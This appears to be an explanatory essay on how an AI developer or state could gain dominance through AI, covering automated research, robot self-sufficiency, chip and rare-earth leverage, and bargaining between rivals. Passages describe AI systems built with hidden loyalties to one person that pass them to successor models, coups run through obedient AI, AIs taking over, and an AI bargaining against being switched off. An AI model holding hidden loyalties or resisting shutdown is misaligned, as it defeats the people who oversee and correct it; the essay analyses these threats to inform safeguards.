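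Investors lose much of their power once they have paid. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's founders will largely control the company through a special share for as long as enough of them stay. Shareholders could refuse to fund another data centre, but they could not easily stop the founders from using those already built. Investors can therefore restrain a developer only while it needs more money, and they could hardly restrain a state that pays for its AI out of taxes.

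### Research staff

When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. The employees were so hard to replace that they could overrule the board, which was legally in charge. But they used this power to restore the chief executive, so a company's dependence on its staff doesn't always restrain the person who runs it.

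AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, have since taken over part of the staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much they speed up research inside the company. In October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the gain may have come from researchers learning to choose more suitable tasks.

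AI agents' results depend heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A company that relied on agents alone would therefore have trouble improving the software that serves its customers.

An agent that has moderate success on single tasks can still fail at almost every long project. If a project takes ten tasks in a row and an agent has a 46 percent chance at each, it will finish about one project in 2,400. If it can tell when it has failed, and can try each task up to five times with the same chance every time, it will finish about 62 percent of projects. Whether agents can do without people therefore depends a great deal on how well they judge their own work. The Rundown AI reports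 that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. The same researchers value the help, though. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

OpenAI wrote in a September post that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a model could train its own successor from start to finish before then. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expected to see this within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept with a model less advanced than the best.

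According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A developer may therefore make its staff replaceable to stay in business, even if it has no wish to dominate.

In an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluator METR, suggests judging automation by what would happen if the people left. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make some progress alone, however slow. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing all the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when the work would go faster without the people. By this test, a staff walkout could stop a company's research before adequacy, would only slow it between adequacy and supremacy, and would speed it up at supremacy.

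Cotra thinks AI research has probably not reached adequacy, because agents left alone would get stuck within weeks. She expects it to get there in the next couple of years, with parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. These dates are one forecaster's guesses. She also admits that outsiders may not notice when AI reaches adequacy, because nobody would hand research over to a system that could barely do it.

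### When machines could keep themselves going

A company that no longer needed researchers would still need miners, electricians and chip engineers. Cotra (2026) argues in *Self-sufficient AI* that within five to ten years, AI systems could plausibly survive and multiply without any people. In a debate in Asterisk, she called this more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

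Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful today more because of poor software than poor hardware. She assumes that AI will become much more intelligent, and that companies will automate physical work at the same time as mental work. Lee thinks robot hands are still far worse than human ones, and that robots break down too often and cost too much to repair. He once expected one company's pavement delivery robots to be everywhere soon. Six years later they worked well but were still uncommon, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits held them back.

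Even good robots would take time to build in large numbers. Denain and Rivière, in *How fast could robot production scale up*, point out that software can spread almost instantly, while every robot needs parts, factories and workers. For example, if factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and 160 million after fourteen. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. If one robot could replace one person, factories would have made enough robots after 11 to 13 years.

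This result depends heavily on how long the robots last. If each robot had to be scrapped after a week, fewer than 100,000 would be working at the end of the tenth year. But growth could speed up once robots build robots. *The industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Starting from a doubling time of one year, ten doublings would then take two to seven and a half years. Nobody has yet seen an industry grow this way, so Lee's experience with delivery robots is probably a better guide to the early years than to the later ones.

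Machines could also take longer to replace workers whose knowledge nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know the right settings for particular machines. Cotra replies that AI companies could profitably train systems to do this work, or that very intelligent systems could learn it by trial and error. Her answer is weaker for the many small suppliers behind the chip factories, where automating each job is less profitable, but she expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs.

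An actor could become very hard to stop while it still needs other people's work. Lee accepts that an AI could run a whole society by telling people with cameras and earpieces exactly what to do, perhaps a decade or more before robots can do everything. These workers would need little skill, so the AI could replace anyone who refused. He thinks it would still need tens of millions of them, since somebody has to be at each mine and telephone pole. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people an AI would need, because if the number fell to a few thousand, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

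### How unequal dependence becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how a state can control another by threatening to stop trading with it. The threat is stronger the more the other side gains from the trade and the longer it would need to find a substitute. Hirschman showed how Nazi Germany used this power in south-eastern Europe. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Germany could therefore have done Bulgaria severe harm by ending the trade, with little harm to itself.

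The same reasoning explains whether an AI developer or a chip factory has more bargaining power. Suppose a factory sells a tenth of its output to one developer, and other buyers would take that share within a month. If the two stopped trading, the factory would lose less than 1 percent of a year's sales, but the developer might get no new chips for four years. If chips later became plentiful, bargaining power would shift to the developer even if neither company had changed how it works, because the developer could buy elsewhere and the factory could lose a tenth of its sales.

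Hirschman criticised his own argument in a 1978 essay, *Beyond Asymmetry*. He wrote that a small country cares far more about an unequal relationship than the large one does, and so may work harder to escape it. A leading AI developer has the same motive to escape dependence, and it has unusual means of doing so, because its own product might help it design chips and automate factories.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the argument from pairs of countries to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Payments, data and goods tend to flow through a few central points. A state with legal authority over such a point can watch what passes through it or shut others out. In 2012, for example, the Belgian payments network SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, after American pressure. A state can therefore badly hurt a country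 it hardly trades with.

Chips and rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, are now the most important examples of leading countries' dependence on others. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for about a week because it lacked magnets.

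The two governments then eased some of their restrictions. China announced much wider controls in October 2025, but after a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping it suspended them until 10 November 2026. Its licensing rules from April 2025 stayed in force. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip it had previously kept from China, but it continued to restrict newer chips. Each government had enough power to make the other bargain, but not enough to make it give in.

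Rare earths also matter for the forecasts about robots, because robots' motors use rare-earth magnets. Musk said in April 2025 that China's export controls had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. A company that wanted to replace its suppliers with robots would first need those suppliers to help build the robots.

Export controls tend to weaken with use, because the countries they target look for other sources of supply. China has put more effort into its own lithography machines since losing access to foreign ones, and in 2025 the American defence department bought a stake in a rare-earth producer. Controls also protect against a leading actor only if someone else holds them. If the American government led in AI, its authority over the chip trade would strengthen its lead, and the main restraint would have to come from China's control of rare earths or from allies such as the Netherlands.

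A sole supplier can make it harder or easier for one actor to become dominant. If ten companies made lithography machines, all ten would have to refuse to sell to a dangerous buyer to stop it, whereas ASML could stop it alone. But an actor that gained control of ASML could deny the machines to all its rivals.

### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Rulers depend on other people for coercion too. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to pay out money, and workers went on strike. Kapp gave up within a week. During a coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days.

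However, refusal is an unreliable protection. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army removed him, and other units carried out the attack. As with the East India Company's soldiers and lenders, refusal can work only if enough people refuse at the same time.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove even this protection by doing the work of people who might refuse. They describe how a head of state could openly build military and administrative AI systems that obey one person, or a company's leaders could hide such a loyalty in systems they sell to governments. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to the next models they help to build. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

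A leading actor could seize power without being self-sufficient. Someone who seizes power needs armed force and a working administration immediately, but power-station workers usually keep working under a new government because they need their wages. An AI-assisted coup might therefore succeed long before robots could run the power stations.

Replacing people with copies of one AI also reduces the number of independent decisions. If a plot involves 100 officers and each independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. If the officers are instead 100 copies of one system that all make the same decision, the chance is still 5 percent. This uniformity could protect people if developers trained the system well, because every copy would then refuse an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to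 help with coups, to let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and to avoid giving a few people sole access to the most dangerous abilities.

Armies are usually slow to give new systems control of weapons, and no country could yet fight without soldiers. Opponents of a coup would also have AI, unless the plotters were well ahead. These obstacles make a robot coup unlikely in the next few years, but they matter less against a government that uses AI for surveillance and administration while human soldiers stay in their barracks. They also depend on governments noticing the danger before they replace most of the people who could refuse orders.

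Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without a coup. Companies pay attention to people because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to serve people. The losses can reinforce one another, since companies that need few workers may use their wealth to influence laws. No single actor has to plan this or end up dominant, but people would have less to withhold from an actor that later tried to dominate them.

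A common reply is that people would still have votes, property and AI advisers of their own, and could use them to change course. This is a good reason to think the process is not inevitable. But anyone who slows down may lose out to competitors, so a government that kept people in important jobs could fall behind one that did not.

States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when rulers need few taxpayers. Many are authoritarian, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a comparison. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians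 to staff its hospitals, ministries and army, so even the states most dependent on oil are a weak test of what full automation could do.

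## Whether rivals can catch up with a fast-growing lead or bargain over it

An actor that no longer needs other people's work may still face rivals close behind it. They can match its weapons and defences if they acquire its knowledge soon enough and it can't do too much in the meantime. Rivals who expect to fall behind can also try to reach an agreement while they still have something to bargain with.

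### How large the leads are

The best public models perform very similarly on tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single score for each model. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google had not been so close to the top since February. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) equates 8 points with about four months of progress, so Google was roughly six weeks behind.

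Open-weight models trail further behind. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with enough chips can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time from the first day a public closed model reached a given open model's score to the day the open model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
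|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind by 3 December 2026, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. In cybersecurity, which matters more for dominance than most skills, Barry found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

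All these figures leave out unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how many months ahead these models are. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, a rival that is three months behind the public model is six months behind the company.

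The head start can be valuable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that before its general release, Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Sottiaux as saying that the model raised productivity so much that the team moved some plans forward by six months. This is an employee's public boast about the company's own product, so it is weak evidence of the advantage's size, though some advantage is plausible.

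The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, he argues that a release takes work on safeguards, legal questions and features for the public, which slows research. A company racing towards much more capable AI may decide that the revenue from a release isn't worth the delay.

### How knowledge reaches rivals

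Developers learn from one another through publications, staff moves, imitation and theft. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not publish its training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, along with its weights and a paper describing the method. Other developers could then start from DeepSeek's account. But even open developers hold some things back. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included all the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

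Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave to join or start a rival. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who moves can't lawfully take confidential documents but will remember which ideas failed, and this can save a rival months of experiments.

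Even without such help, a developer can imitate a better model through distillation, training its own model on the better model's answers. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that the American government accused China in September 2026 of distilling American models on a massive scale, and that China denied it. But distillation requires access to the better model, so a company that keeps its best model internal protects it from imitation as well as from misuse.

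A rival could briefly catch up with the leader by stealing its model's weights. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the FBI arrested an alleged spy at OpenAI in October. But a rival with stolen weights would fall behind again unless it had the computing power and methods to build the next model as quickly as the leader.

Companies are trying to slow their rivals' progress in catching up. The AI evaluator METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This implies that Anthropic believes it knows useful things its rivals don't.

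Hanson's expectation that AI developers would copy one another has held up well so far, since rivals have usually caught up with public models within months. But most of the evidence comes from a period when companies released their best models soon after training them. If they stop doing so, rivals will have less to copy.

### The same kind of discovery at two companies

Rivals can also catch up by making discoveries independently. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discovery in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical and had always existed, but generations of human experts had missed them.

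This is good evidence that neither company was far ahead of the other in this field. If one had been two years ahead, it would probably have found such weaknesses long before its rival. But the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so one may have known several months before the other. The statement also doesn't make clear whether both found the same weaknesses.

A similar case from the 1970s had a much longer gap. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician working for British intelligence, devised the encryption method now called RSA. Three researchers at MIT invented it independently in 1977, which ended the British lead after four years. They did not know they had been behind, because Cocks's work was not made public until 1997.

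Anthropic and OpenAI also work in similar ways. Both train large models on similar chips and test their models' skill at cryptography before release. It is therefore not very surprising that both found weaknesses at about the same time, and the case is weaker evidence about a company that discovers a very different way to build AI.

Catching up with a discovery doesn't always protect anyone from it. A second company that learns to break a code can also attack, but everyone who uses the code remains exposed until they replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, which they had originally expected to take several years. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. But with a more dangerous discovery, a lead of a few weeks could matter if the defence took months. The two companies promptly told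 the American government what they had found, whereas an actor that wanted to dominate would have kept it secret.

### What a few months are worth

A lead of three months is worth more when progress is fast. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the longest horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

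The formula derived earlier gives a leader a horizon 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as a follower's, where *L* is the lead and *d* is the doubling time. The table also includes two shorter doubling times, in case progress speeds up.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 | 64 |
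| 1 year | 10 | 102 | 4,096 |

At the present pace, a developer three months behind a model that can manage 27-hour tasks would have one that can manage tasks of about 15 hours. That is a real disadvantage, but it hardly seems enough to let the leader rule the world. If the doubling time fell to a month, the follower's model would manage tasks of just over three hours.

Until recently, open-weight models seemed to be catching up with closed ones. Mozilla calculated from METR's data that open models reached a given time horizon 4.4 months after closed models, but that their horizon was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that closed models have since sped up, so open models may no longer be gaining on them.

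A model with twice the time horizon, however, isn't twice as likely to succeed in a cyberattack or win a war. The difference might be irrelevant if both models can do everything an attack requires, or decisive if the crucial step takes 20 hours and only one of them can manage it. Horizons are also measured largely on software tasks with answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An actor seeking dominance would need good judgement about politics and strategy, where it gets few chances to practise and may wait years to learn whether it was right.

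### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could speed up because AI now helps build AI. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Using Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index as the main measurement, METR estimates that progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR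 is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations for the difference besides Anthropic pulling away from the rest. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests. The near tie on Epoch's index also counts against a growing lead, though that index covers only public models.

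If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. A company makes better models partly through better methods and partly through more computing for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally,

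*research output* = √(*labour* × *computing for experiments*)

If computing is fixed, doubling research output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI has multiplied the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve, although people's estimates of their own productivity are not very reliable.

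The same formula implies that a company would need a hundred times the labour to make its methods improve ten times as fast. A company whose AI could do nearly all of its research might have that much labour, because it could run very many copies of the AI.

Suppose two companies use the same methods, but one is three months behind the other. The leader's AI learns to do research by itself, which makes the leader's progress ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. At the present doubling time, its horizon is then over 300 times as long as the rival's. If a shortage of computing limits the speed-up to a factor of three, the leader has made only nine months' worth of progress, and its horizon is less than six times as long. Whether a small lead can become a huge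 one therefore depends heavily on bottlenecks.

Some forecasters expect the faster version soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

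### Bottlenecks

Others think the acceleration will run into obstacles. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI provides more research labour, which produces more research, which in turn makes better AI. Progress keeps accelerating only if the whole loop is strong enough, much as Yudkowsky's *k* must be above one.

Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first part of the loop look much stronger. They also count against the view of economists who expected a shortage of computing to block any large speed-up, since the pace of progress has already doubled. But computing for experiments could still become scarce later. Some methods may also need very large training runs to show whether they work, and a company that can't afford larger runs would then improve more slowly however many researchers it had. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent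 further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted much of that analysis.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) initially accepted METR's conclusions but grew more doubtful about what people inferred from them. METR ruled out faster growth in computing for training as an explanation for the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks growth in computing for experiments probably explains part of it. If so, AI labour has contributed less than it seems, and the leader's speed depends more on chips it has to buy from others.

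Tadepalli's other objection, which matters more for dominance, is that METR studied progress towards automating AI research, and an AI that is excellent at AI research may still lack the data to become excellent at diplomacy, warfare or manufacturing. Epoch AI also found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. A leader might therefore have an enormous advantage in software and an ordinary one in most other fields, though excellent software might still be enough for a devastating cyberattack.

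Many of these bottlenecks would affect followers too. If computing power limits progress, the leader can stay ahead by owning more of it, and a rival that knows all the leader's methods still couldn't use them as well. Bottlenecks reduce the danger mainly by giving others more time to react.

### Why a fast shift can defeat a bargain

Rivals who cannot keep up might still make a deal with the leader. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's answer to a conflict between people and AIs of roughly human ability. The answer applies just as well to a leading company or state and its rivals.

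Suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the pot the two sides are dividing. If they fight, A can expect to get *p*(1 − *d*) of the pot and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Peace preserves the share *d*, which they can split so that both are better off than if they fought, as in Salib and Goldstein's example. If A has a 70 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 10 percent of the pot, any peaceful division that gives A between 63 and 73 percent is better for both.

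Such a deal can fail because the sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance in this example, each will demand at least 0.54, and the two demands together exceed the pot. Goldstein expects disagreements like this to be common with AI. Nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of victory, and there have been no earlier wars between people and AIs to learn from. When companies keep their best models secret, rivals have even less information.

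Deals can also fail when both sides agree about the odds, if one of them is growing stronger and can't be trusted to keep its promises later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind many wars caused by commitment problems.

Suppose that two sides divide 100 in each of ten rounds. They can fight once, at a cost of 10 to each side, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining side would win with probability 0.5 if it fought now, but only 0.1 from the second round onwards. Fighting now is worth

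0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490

If the declining side waits, it can get at most the whole 100 in the first round. After that, 900 remains, and the rising side could get 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800 by fighting, so it will leave the declining side at most 100. Waiting is therefore worth at most 200, and the declining side attacks.

Each side can expect 490 from the war, less than the 500 it would get if they shared every round equally. The rising side would gladly promise to share equally, but both sides know in advance that it will do better by breaking the promise once it is stronger.

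Peace becomes possible if the conditions change enough. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Situation | Fighting now | Most from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 490 | 200 |
| The declining side's chance falls only to 0.45 | 490 | 515 |
| War costs each side 160 | 340 | 350 |
| Peaceful trade gives the declining side 30 a round | 490 | 500 |

Trade reverses the choice if it is worth more than 29 a round to the declining side, because ten rounds then make up for the missing 290. But these gains are worth nothing to the declining side if the rising side can use its new strength to take them, and they are worth less if the rising side soon stops trading. If the rising side expects to replace its partners with robots after three rounds, trade would have to be worth more than 97 a round. So trade can prevent this kind of war, but it is least effective when the leader is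 becoming self-sufficient as well as stronger.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in nine equal steps, delaying the war by a round never lowers its value of fighting by more than 90. The rising side can make up for that loss out of the 100 available in the round, so the two can keep the peace throughout the shift. If the whole fall comes at once, a one-round delay lowers the value of fighting from 490 to 80, which is more than the rising side can make up for in a single round. Goldstein cites a later paper by Fearon, which similarly concluded that rational states can often bargain their way through a gradual shift.

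Governments have sometimes launched preventive attacks, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons and could expect to lose that advantage. One likely reason is that even the winner of such a war would have suffered enormous losses, as in the third row of the table. A government might lose much less by attacking a data centre than by fighting the Soviet Union, and it would lose even less with a cyberattack, so governments might be more willing to use force against an AI project. A leader that expected an attack might strike first or hide its progress.

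Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. Goldstein's example is an agreement that lets people switch an AI off, which would immediately weaken the AI and leave it with less to bargain with later. A leading company would face the same problem if it offered to share its methods or hand over some of its chips.

The argument assumes there is someone to bargain with. Readers of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that neither people nor AIs would form a united side, and that a dangerous AI might be no more open to negotiation than a hurricane. Goldstein replied to the first objection that the AIs need only act together well enough to compete with states. Both objections are weaker when the leader is a company or a government, which negotiate all the time. Like the article with Salib, Goldstein's paper does not cover AIs vastly stronger than people.

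### Slowing the shift

If sudden shifts are the problem, slowing them down should help, and Goldstein proposes a cap on improvements in AI capabilities. Patel describes a milder rule suggested by Amodei, under which a company that trained a new model would have to wait before using it to help build a more capable one. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later.

The effect of a rule like this depends heavily on who follows it. If every developer waits and the doubling time rises from 3.6 to 7.2 months, a three-month lead makes the leader's horizon only 1.3 times as long as the follower's, down from 1.8. But if only the leader waits 90 days, it could lose nearly all of its 93-day lead over the best open-weight model. It would probably lose less, since its staff could keep working with older models. Still, a company that fears its rivals has good reason to refuse to wait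 unless they do too.

Patel would also require the company to release the model to the public during the wait. Rivals and governments could then see what the leader has, which would reduce the danger of miscalculation, and they could use the model themselves. Patel accepts that the released version might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to overtake companies that were waiting. This restriction would also make the model less useful for catching up. Release would also give criminals access to more capable models, although Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its own successor.

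A promise to slow down also has a commitment problem, because each company gains by breaking it if the others keep it. Governments could enforce it at home, but an agreement between rival states would be harder. In September 2026 a White House adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for them. The United States and China opened talks on AI safety around the same time, as Linford (2026) reports in *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*.

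Even willing governments would need a way to check that nobody was cheating. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector would also need to know what the chips inside were doing and whether a company was using a model it had never announced. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that a small outside team can learn a lot about a company's research. But Anthropic had agreed to the visit, did not give METR unrestricted access to its systems, and could remove confidential information from the published report. A government deciding whether to give up its chance to act early would probably want inspectors with much stronger powers.
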